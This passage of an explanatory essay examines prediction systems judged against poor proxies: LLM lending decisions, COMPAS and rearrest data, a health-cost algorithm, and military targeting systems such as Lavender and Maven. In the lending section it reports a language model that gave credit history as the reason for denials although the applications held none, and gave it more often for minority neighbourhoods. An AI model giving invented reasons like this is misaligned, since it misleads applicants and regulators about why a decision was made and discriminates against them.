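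Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1. Under some of these instructions, the models cited "Other" even more often for minority neighbourhoods, which leaves an applicant with nothing to correct or dispute.

These models are far weaker than the best commercial ones, and the files contained no credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had no better information. The study also couldn't measure their accuracy, because real lenders had refused all these applications and nobody knows which applicants would have repaid.

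*MortarBench* (2026) tested language models on an earlier step, in which a mortgage agent reads bank statements and looks for money from abroad. Researchers inserted transfers that differed only in the sender's name. Seven models classified 15.7 per cent of transfers from people with English names as foreign, and a far higher share when the name came from another language. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the difference but didn't remove it. The models were supposed to identify where the money came from, but they were using the language of the sender's name as a shortcut.

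### What the law asks lenders to show

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Citing internal standards isn't enough. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving these reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, along with a later one about lenders who simply tick a reason on the sample form. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, so the duty to give reasons remains.

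Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's Regulation B has also no longer covered discrimination by effect, where a neutral policy disadvantages one group more than others without good reason. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. According to KPMG (2026), the Fair Housing Act and state laws on this kind of discrimination are unchanged, so a mortgage lender whose model's output varies with neighbourhood, as Llama's did, could still face a claim.

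Two rulings of the European Union's Court of Justice apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to credit scores. The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR's restrictions on such decisions therefore apply to the agency, and neither company can avoid responsibility by saying the other made the decision.

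The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated assessment had led a phone company to refuse a woman a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the scoring company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests.

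The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers will have to meet standards of accuracy and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. That regulation does not amend the GDPR, on which both rulings rest, although the European Commission separately proposed in November 2025 to reword the GDPR's article on automated decisions. The requirement for representative data could be the most important of the AI Act's rules here, because a lender that trains and tests its score only on people it accepted will find it hard to argue that they represent everyone who applies.

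### Whether a stated reason is evidence of tracking

A bank might tell Lucie that it refused her because she missed three payments. This reason supports the score only if the missed payments actually lowered it and are a sign that someone like her will default.

The first condition can fail outright. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a model adapted for finance often gave credit history as a reason for denial, although the applications contained no credit history. It did so more often for minority neighbourhoods. In Georgia, it gave this reason in 52.6 per cent of denials for Black neighbourhoods, against 45.9 per cent for other neighbourhoods. A refusal letter based on these outputs would look specific and meet the law's formal requirements, but the reason would be invented.

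A good record doesn't show that a reason is genuine either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which two credit models made identical predictions for everyone in the data, though gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history. A bank would have to change the entries and rerun the score to find out which model it had. The kind of explanation the court suggested in the Austrian case, such as "you would have been accepted with one missed payment fewer", is useful because anyone with access to the system can test it.

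That test still concerns only the score, not whether missed payments predict default among borrowers. The evidence on that question comes mostly from people who were given loans, so it is strong for applicants who resemble them and weaker for the rest. Some reasons that a bank gives honestly have little bearing on repayment. If the bank refuses Lucie because her credit history is too short, the reason is true, but it shows that the bank knows little about her, not that she would fail to repay.

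## Reoffending: predicting arrests in place of crimes

Like banks, courts are missing some outcomes, and they also have more trouble observing the rest. A bank notices when a borrower stops paying, but the police miss many crimes, so the records behind most reoffending tools show only whether the police arrested someone again. Supporters of the tools treat these arrests as a fair substitute for crimes, while critics think the arrests depend as much on the police as on the defendants.

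### Two districts

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in a northern district and 1,000 in a southern one, and 300 in each district commit another crime. The police arrest two thirds of the reoffenders in the north and one third in the south, and they never arrest anyone by mistake.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Share of them the police catch | two thirds | one third |
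| Rearrests | 200 | 100 |
| Rearrest rate | 20% | 10% |

People in both districts are equally likely to reoffend, and their risk is above 20 per cent. But a system perfectly calibrated to arrests will give northerners an average risk of 20 per cent and southerners 10 per cent. A judge who reads these numbers as the risk of another crime will wrongly think northerners are twice as dangerous as southerners and underestimate the risk in both districts.

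A held-out test does not reveal the problem, because its labels are arrests too. Even a crude system that gave every northerner a score of 20 and every southerner a score of 10 would have an AUC of 0.60 for predicting arrests, but its AUC for predicting crimes would be 0.50, no better than chance.

The chance of a rearrest is the product of two other chances:

P(rearrest) = P(new crime) × P(arrest | new crime)

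Dividing 20 per cent by two thirds, or 10 per cent by one third, gives 30 per cent. But a developer who has only arrest records can't do this division, because the records don't show how many offenders the police missed. National figures give a rough idea of how much the police miss. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics in which the police cleared, or roughly solved, 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes.

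Those are rates per crime, not per criminal. If a burglar has a 19.4 per cent chance of arrest each time, the chance of at least one arrest in ten burglaries is

1 − 0.806<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.88

so arrests are a much better sign of persistent offending than of a single lapse. That is a real point in favour of using them, but it doesn't make them comparable between places where the police catch people at different rates.

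Using the scores can widen the gap. If police chiefs respond to the northern scores by moving officers north, the police might catch 80 per cent of reoffenders there and only 20 per cent in the south. Rearrest rates would become 24 and 6 per cent, and the next version of the system would rate northerners four times as risky, although nobody's behaviour had changed. Probation can have a similar effect, since probation officers who test high-scoring people for drugs more often will catch more of them.

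### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. A construct is a concept that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or risk of reoffending. To measure a construct, researchers choose things they can observe and assume how these relate to it. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the concept.

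It differs from statistical reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar outputs at different times. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, so that measurement was unreliable. The system for the two districts could give the same person the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The system has face validity, because its scores look plausible. Content validity requires a measurement to cover the whole concept and nothing else. The system does badly on this, because arrests leave out undetected crimes and, outside the example, some arrests are of innocent people. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures that researchers have already validated. Agreement can mislead here, because two tools trained on arrests will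 tend to agree whether or not either predicts crime accurately. A score lacks discriminant validity if it varies with something it shouldn't, such as the number of patrols.

Predictive validity here means whether the measurement predicts related facts that the developers left out of the model, such as the crimes people admit to in confidential surveys, rather than accuracy on held-out cases. Hypothesis validity is whether the scores support well-founded claims about the concept, for instance that people commit fewer crimes as they age. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. A court deciding whether to adopt a tool has to consider both whether its measurements are right and whether using them does harm, even if a harmful use doesn't make a measurement wrong.

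### Costs in place of illness

The most clearly measured failure of this kind comes from medicine. American health systems often choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses by using a commercial system that predicts how much each patient's care will cost. They do this on the assumption that sicker people need more care and therefore cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

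The reason was unequal access to care. If two patients are equally ill but one can't get appointments, less money will be spent on that patient, and a system that predicts costs accurately will give him a lower score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those receiving extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5 per cent.

Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing the label, so that the system no longer predicted cost alone, reduced the bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators wrote to the parent company of the system's maker, asking it to show that the system didn't discriminate.

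The researchers could discover the problem because they could compare what insurers had spent on patients with blood pressure and test results, which show how ill a patient is regardless of spending. Courts have no second record as good as this. Surveys of victims can show how many crimes never reach the police, but usually not who committed them, and defendants have strong reason to lie about their own crimes.

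### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS, which Rudin compared with a four-line model, was made by a company then called Northpointe and rates defendants from 1 to 10. The best-known ruling on its use is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

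Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that his sentence should be based on facts about him and not about a group, and that the tool shouldn't use his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the score. It also thought that leaving out sex would make the tool misclassify both men and women.

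The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may give it some weight when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. In practice, this decision is hard to separate from the decision to imprison, because a judge who thinks an offender can't be safely supervised in the community will usually send them to prison. The court didn't have to resolve this for Loomis, since it found that the trial judge had given the score little or no weight and would have passed the same sentence without it.

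Presentence reports with a COMPAS score must now include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk people, and that some studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. The warnings also state that the tool wasn't designed for sentencing and that nobody had yet validated it on people from Wisconsin. None of them mentions that the tool's makers test it against arrests. Loomis's report described the scores as predicting whether people with a similar history would "commit another crime".

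Arrests also go into the score. One of the 21 answers recorded Loomis's 12 previous arrests. In the two-district example, northerners would have more arrests than southerners for the same conduct, so their scores could be higher even if the formula didn't include where they lived.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks the court was too lenient about validation. In *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026), he complains that the judges recognised the importance of testing a tool on people like the defendant but didn't insist on it. They also protected the company's trade secret, which makes it harder for defendants to find out whom the company tested the tool on. He has less sympathy for the complaint about group data, because a psychiatrist who calls someone dangerous also relies on what other people have done. This is a good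 answer to a court that admits a psychiatrist's testimony but excludes statistical evidence, though it doesn't settle whether statistics about others can ever justify punishing someone.

### ProPublica and the maker's reply

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they had been arrested again within two years of being scored. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* quotes a guide by Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, that describes the score as predicting a new "offense". Northpointe had also counted new arrests in its own 2009 study.

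| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows, which show mistakes. Among defendants who were not caught reoffending, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were caught, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

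Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. Its main evidence was figures like those in the bottom row, which show that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants. It also argued that ProPublica should have counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica answered that doing so made the gap even larger, because black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who didn't reoffend to have a high score.

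*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica applied its two-year limit wrongly and kept too many people with new arrests in its data. This makes the rates of 51 and 39 per cent and the figures in the bottom row too high, but leaves the two rows about mistakes essentially unchanged.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that when two groups have different rearrest rates, a tool like COMPAS can't have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across the groups. To prove this for a group of N people, let p be the share whom the police rearrest, m the share of those rearrested whom the tool misses, and v the predictive value, which is the share of flagged people whom the police rearrest.

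The tool correctly flags pN(1 − m) people. Since these are a share v of everyone it flags, the number it flags wrongly is

pN(1 − m) × (1 − v)/v

There are (1 − p)N people with no new arrest. Dividing by that number gives the false-alarm rate:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If the predictive value and miss rate are the same for both groups but the rearrest rates differ, the false-alarm rates must differ too. For example, suppose a tool has a predictive value of 60 per cent and misses 40 per cent of reoffenders in both groups. If the rearrest rates are 51 and 39 per cent, the false-alarm rates will be about 42 and 26 per cent.

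A tool can avoid this only if its flags are always right, so that neither group has any false alarms, or always wrong, which would make it useless. If a low score must also mean the same thing for both groups, all of the tool's predictions have to be correct.

So ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly, and no better formula could have satisfied them both. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute is about values. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants the same chance of release as anyone else who won't. A score that is equally informative about both races may not give him that chance.

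Although the conflict is unavoidable, a county can choose how to respond to it. It could give black defendants the same false-alarm rate as white defendants while keeping predictive values equal, but Chouldechova calculates that this would mean missing about 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffend. It could instead accept different predictive values by setting a different cut-off for each group. It could also change what follows from a high score, because a false alarm does far less harm if it leads to an offer of job training than if it leads to jail.

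### The same tool, checked against crimes

The proof would hold even if the label recorded something else, such as whether a person moved house. It doesn't address whether arrests are a good measure of crimes, so it can't show whether COMPAS tracks reoffending. Chouldechova acknowledges this and warns that tests of fairness may mislead if the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another.

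They can mislead badly, as the two districts show. Suppose a tool flags 300 people in each district, of whom 180 will reoffend and 120 won't, and that the police are as likely to catch a flagged reoffender as an unflagged one.

| | Crimes, either district | Arrests, north | Arrests, south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 17.1% | 22.5% | 26.7% |

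The tool treats the districts identically when reoffending is measured by crimes, but a flag seems twice as predictive in the north when it is measured by arrests. An auditor who insisted on equal predictive value for arrests would make the developer flag fewer people in the south or more in the north. The tool would then treat people who were equally likely to reoffend differently depending on their district.

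The gap between 51 and 39 per cent in Broward County could reflect differences in crime, in policing or in both, and the arrest records alone can't show how much each contributed. Predicting only violent crime would reduce the effect of policing somewhat, since victims often report a robbery wherever they live, while the police mostly find drugs where they search for them. But violent crimes are rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would reoffend violently went on to do so.

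### Comparing the score with people

A judge who sets the score aside still has to form a view of the defendant, so it matters whether people predict better than the score does. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, listing each defendant's age, sex, current charge and number of past adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right about 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS about 65 per cent. A simple formula using only two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS.

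Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* disputed the paper's statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. It said that most of them are used to assess what help a person needs and play no part in the prediction. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the federal courts, argued that COMPAS had outperformed individual participants and did about as well as 20 of them pooling their answers.

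A larger experiment showed that the result depends heavily on the conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. When they copied the earlier set-up, they got nearly the same result. But the original participants had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do. About half of the defendants had also been arrested again, so participants who tended to predict a new arrest weren't wrong very often.

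For violent crime, where only 11 per cent had a new arrest, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, no better than always predicting "no arrest". Participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, mainly because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare rearrest was.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and tools could rank defendants by risk. In one group they added details such as work, education and drug use. The half of the defendants whom participants considered riskiest included 58 per cent of those who went back to prison, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The half picked out by an established questionnaire, the LSI-R, included 74 per cent. The extra details improved the rankings made by the researchers' own statistical model but did little to improve the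 participants' rankings.

This is good evidence that formulas can beat untrained people at combining information. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the findings, but also that the studies showed that neither people nor tools are close to perfect. None of the participants was a judge deciding a real case, and every comparison counted a new arrest or a return to prison as reoffending. A person who correctly thought northerners and southerners equally likely to reoffend would have scored worse than a formula that reflected the difference in policing.

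### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, the computer scientists Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticize systems that base decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their future, such as whether they will reoffend. They argue that these systems share flaws that are hard to fix by technical means and that cancel out the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They would treat every such system as illegitimate by default, until its developer explains how it avoids the flaws.

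The mismatch between arrests and crimes is one of these flaws. Another is that the people a system judges may differ from the people in its training data, as would be true in Wisconsin if the national sample wasn't like the state's offenders. Social outcomes are hard to predict with any method, differences in accuracy between groups may have no technical remedy, and people can change their behaviour to get better scores. Giving people a proper way to challenge their scores takes time and staff, which uses up the savings that made the system attractive.

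Their most important objection is that a good prediction isn't enough to decide what to do. Suppose a court has one place on a drug treatment programme and two defendants. Treatment would lower Adam's chance of reoffending from 60 to 55 per cent, and Ben's from 40 to 20 per cent. If the court gives the place to the defendant with the higher predicted risk, it will choose Adam, although treating Ben would reduce the risk by four times as much. The court would make the same mistake even with a perfect forecast of what would happen without treatment.

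For a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents. They changed their argument somewhat, and now say that this kind of decision-making fails "on its own terms", so even someone who cares only about accuracy and efficiency should be dissatisfied with it. All four also co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which argues that putting a prediction system into use is a change of policy, and that researchers should study how the change affects people as well as how well the system predicts.

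The best reply is that the alternative is a judge who predicts danger from the untested generalisations Chiao described. She has learned them partly from the same skewed arrests, and she may be no better at choosing between Adam and Ben. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professionals. If a tool is illegitimate until someone proves otherwise, it seems arbitrary not to hold the judge's hunches to the same standard.

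This reply works only where the law requires a forecast, as it often does for bail. A legislature can order release for everyone charged with minor offences, or send every defendant a reminder of the court date, without anyone having to predict who is dangerous. The Wisconsin court itself called risk tools a poor fit for deciding the length of a sentence, which depends partly on what an offender deserves. The reply also shows only that a tool may predict something better than a judge does. If the tool predicts arrests in place of crimes, a state that adopts it spreads the same error through all its courts.

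### Risk tools in 2025 and 2026

American courts still rely heavily on predictions of risk. According to Slobogin, expert opinion about dangerousness is common at sentencing, at some pretrial detention hearings and in proceedings to commit people to institutions. Courts often ignore the ordinary rules of evidence at these hearings and disagree about what to admit. Some courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded testimony about group risk because it isn't about the individual, while Wisconsin allows it with warnings.

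Slobogin wants courts to check whether a tool predicts the outcome specified in the law. A statute may require a risk of serious violence, while the tool predicts any crime or counts minor assaults as violent. The tool may also predict over the wrong period. A man with a 30 per cent chance of rearrest within two years has about a 3 per cent chance within two months, if the risk is steady, so a two-year score greatly exaggerates the danger of releasing him for two months before his trial. Many tools also rely on facts that can't change, such as past convictions, and so can't show whether treatment or supervision would work as well as prison.

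Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN, which Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. Prisoners earn credits for taking part in programmes, and a prisoner's score affects whether he can use those credits to leave prison earlier. The tool is trained to predict a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, so any unevenness in policing affects its scores.

In England and Wales, probation officers use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, which estimates the chance of "proven reoffending" mainly from age, sex and criminal record. They combine it with a longer assessment, OASys, which covers matters such as housing, work and drug use. A proven reoffence means a conviction or a caution. This label excludes most mistaken arrests, but also crimes where the police caught the offender and the prosecution failed. It also doesn't correct for uneven detection.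 If courts convicted half of the people arrested in each district, the reconviction rates would be 10 and 5 per cent, and northerners would still look twice as risky.

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on a system to predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research. Data on who commits murder is much more reliable than data on most crimes, because few killings go unnoticed and the police investigate them thoroughly. But murder is so rare that even a fairly accurate system would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged, as in Wu and Zhang's calculation about "criminal" faces.

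## Combatants: identifying people when the truth is seldom checked

Armies seldom investigate their own strikes as closely as the police investigate murders. After a missile kills a man whom an army took for a combatant, the people who knew what he did may also be dead, or may live where the army's investigators can't go. A bank learns which borrowers default, and a hospital can check a diagnosis by sending tissue to a laboratory. But an army may keep killing the wrong people without finding out, in which case it has no proven record to justify relying on its AI system.

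### Whom an army may attack

In wars between states, "combatant" is a legal status that the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives to members of the armed forces other than medics and chaplains. The status has no exact equivalent in wars against armed groups, so armies ask instead whom they may lawfully attack. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, said in a statement to the Guardian that these are members of an organised armed group, such as the military wing of Hamas, and anyone who directly participates in hostilities.

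Lawyers disagree about which jobs make someone a member of an armed group. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts only people whose continuing job is to take part in the fighting, so a group's accountant remains a civilian. Some governments would count him as a member. Two lawyers who knew all the facts about the accountant could therefore label him differently, and a system trained on one lawyer's labels would mislabel him according to the other.

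A person's status also changes with time. A farmer who plants a bomb loses his legal protection from attack while he does it, and generally regains it when he goes back to farming. An army may not attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A correct report about the farmer can therefore be out of date by the evening, unlike a biopsy result, which is still good a week later.

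Fighters conceal what they are by wearing ordinary clothes and changing phones. Once they learn which habits lead to missile strikes, they drop those habits, but civilians who know nothing about the system won't think to do the same. Under the Protocol, an army in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one, but a commander can't tell when there is doubt from a system that outputs only "combatant" or "civilian".

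### Tanks and people

Recognising a tank is a much easier problem, because a tank's purpose shows in its shape. Developers can photograph their own tanks from the air and know the right answer for every test image. Even so, Maven, the American military's targeting software, identified objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then, but opponents still use camouflage.

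A camera can also show that a man is carrying a rifle, but not whether he is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the defence company HENSOLDT, use invented scenarios in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* to illustrate the gap between identifying something and judging it. In one, an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school. The AI assistant identifies the vehicle correctly but flags it to the operator as an ineligible target because of the school. A drone then finds wounded soldiers around the vehicle, which is another reason not to attack.

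The vehicle is the same throughout, so better vehicle recognition wouldn't answer the operator's question. In the scenario, the assistant answers it by consulting a store of military rules, and a person makes the decision. Because the scenario is imaginary, it can't show how often a real drone would detect that the soldiers were wounded. In another scenario, a system leans towards misclassifying a fishing boat as military because of its harpoon. The harpoon is a shortcut, like the ink ring, and a heat map reveals that the system is relying on it.

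### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Suppose 1,000,000 adults live in a region and 20,000 of them are combatants. A system correctly classifies 90 per cent of the combatants and 90 per cent of everyone else.

| | Combatants | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 98,000 | 116,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 882,000 | 884,000 |

The share of flagged people who are combatants is

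18,000 / 116,000 ≈ 0.16

so about 84 of every 100 people on the list are not combatants. The cause is the same as with the "criminal" faces: combatants are so rare that 10 per cent of the others greatly outnumber 90 per cent of the combatants.

An officer who calls a system 90 per cent accurate may mean something quite different, that 90 per cent of the people it flags are combatants. If such a system also found 18,000 combatants, it would flag only 2,000 other people. Its false-alarm rate would be

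2,000 / 980,000 ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 per cent instead of 10. The two systems fit the same description, but one puts 49 times as many civilians on the list as the other. A system that flagged nobody at all would be right about 98 per cent of the population.

The better system's figure of 90 per cent also depends on its cut-off. If commanders ask for more names and the developers lower the cut-off, the next 10,000 people added to the list might include only 1,000 combatants, because few are left to find. The list would then contain 19,000 combatants among 30,000 people, or 63 per cent, and the original figure would no longer apply.

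### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, reported in April 2024 that the IDF had used a system of that name to choose people to kill in Gaza. The report relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. In Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and listed as many as 37,000. A passage quoted in Longreads (2024) says officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists and didn't have to examine the underlying intelligence. One source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

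Checking everyone's sex would remove some mistakes, but not enough. If half of the 98,000 non-combatants in the example were women and all the combatants were men, removing the women would leave 67,000 people, of whom 18,000 (27 per cent) would be combatants.

The IDF denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. UPI (2024) reports that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information.

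Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database can contain scores, and a directive to examine every target doesn't show how long officers spent on each one. The allegations also concern the first weeks of the war, as Elliott (2024) notes in *Expedient or Reckless?*, so practice may have changed. But the IDF denies that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist, which contradicts the magazines' sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

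The sources also say that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit got this figure by checking a random sample of the system's predictions. If the sample came from people the system had flagged, the figure is the share of flagged people who were militants, which is the better of the two meanings. It would be wrong to apply the 16 per cent from the example to Lavender. But if 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

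The figure also depends on how reliably the analysts confirmed the names. If they checked 300, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so sample size probably isn't the main problem. The analysts presumably compared the names with other intelligence, and if an informer had wrongly called a man a militant, the system and the check could both repeat his mistake. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers. A system trained on such labels will tend to flag people who live and communicate like rescue workers, and a checker with an equally loose idea of who belongs to Hamas will count them as correct. The 90 per cent would then measure agreement with the army's files, much as SmartCredit's 95 per cent measured agreement with its assessors.

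Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Such errors aren't necessarily corrected after a strike. If an army records every man it kills as a combatant, its system will seem to be almost never wrong. If the army then trains the next version on those records, it will use the mistaken identifications as training labels.

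The number of civilians killed depends on more than the accuracy of the list. Democracy Now! describes a second reported system, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked men on the list so that the military could attack them at home with their families. The law separately forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The IDF says its commanders assess this for each strike, using the information they have beforehand.

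### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's program Maven, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an American air force officer, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and it included Anthropic's language model Claude. American officials said they used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

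One strike on the opening day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare says more than 170 people died. The school was next to, or inside, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Signs of the school were publicly visible: The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

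Press reports, mostly citing unnamed officials, agree that the Americans were working from old intelligence. A letter of 24 July from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data described the building as part of a military base, and that one analyst had questioned this as early as 2019. CNN reports that the databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two of its sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

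The part that AI played is less clear. O'Connor refers to reports that blame both the old intelligence and over-reliance on AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources who blame the people who compile and review target lists. Former military leaders told him that the compound had probably been on a list for years, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti says that Claude is used within Maven to scan and summarise documents quickly, and he concludes that the early speculation blaming AI for the strike was wrong.

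The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing its findings. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers have said that an investigating officer submitted a first version of a report in April and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has held on to it since. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon hadn't released any by 26 November.

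### Wrong outputs and old inputs

If the press reports are right, the school was struck because an old record described the building as military, not because a system mistook a current picture of a school for a barracks. Developers can try to fix that kind of mistake by training the system on more pictures of schools, but more training wouldn't have helped if the system had received only the old record. The remedy for an outdated record is to take new pictures, and to block strikes on any target whose file is too old.

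Testing the software alone wouldn't reveal the danger either, because developers normally use test images whose labels were correct when the pictures were taken. A program could score perfectly and still get people killed when connected to a database that nobody keeps up to date.

The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on the target list. The building had become a school but its entry on the list hadn't changed, so the list wasn't tracking what the building was. A reliabilist should therefore assess the whole process, including the database, the software, the analysts and the commanders, as Schmidt and Blatt would assess a robot together with the officers who use it. Speed makes small faults serious. If 1 per cent of the entries behind 13,000 strikes were out of date in a way that mattered, about 130 strikes would hit the wrong thing.

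Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the disaster, because software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the added walls and separate entrance, and an internet search could have found the school. The Pentagon could easily test this by running such a search over its target lists and having analysts check every school and clinic it turned up. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's new emphasis on protecting civilians. But commanders had reportedly already bypassed warnings, and a better warning system won't help if they bypass it too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The people who order an attack have a duty to take those precautions,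 whatever software they use.

### What reviews, tests and investigations could show

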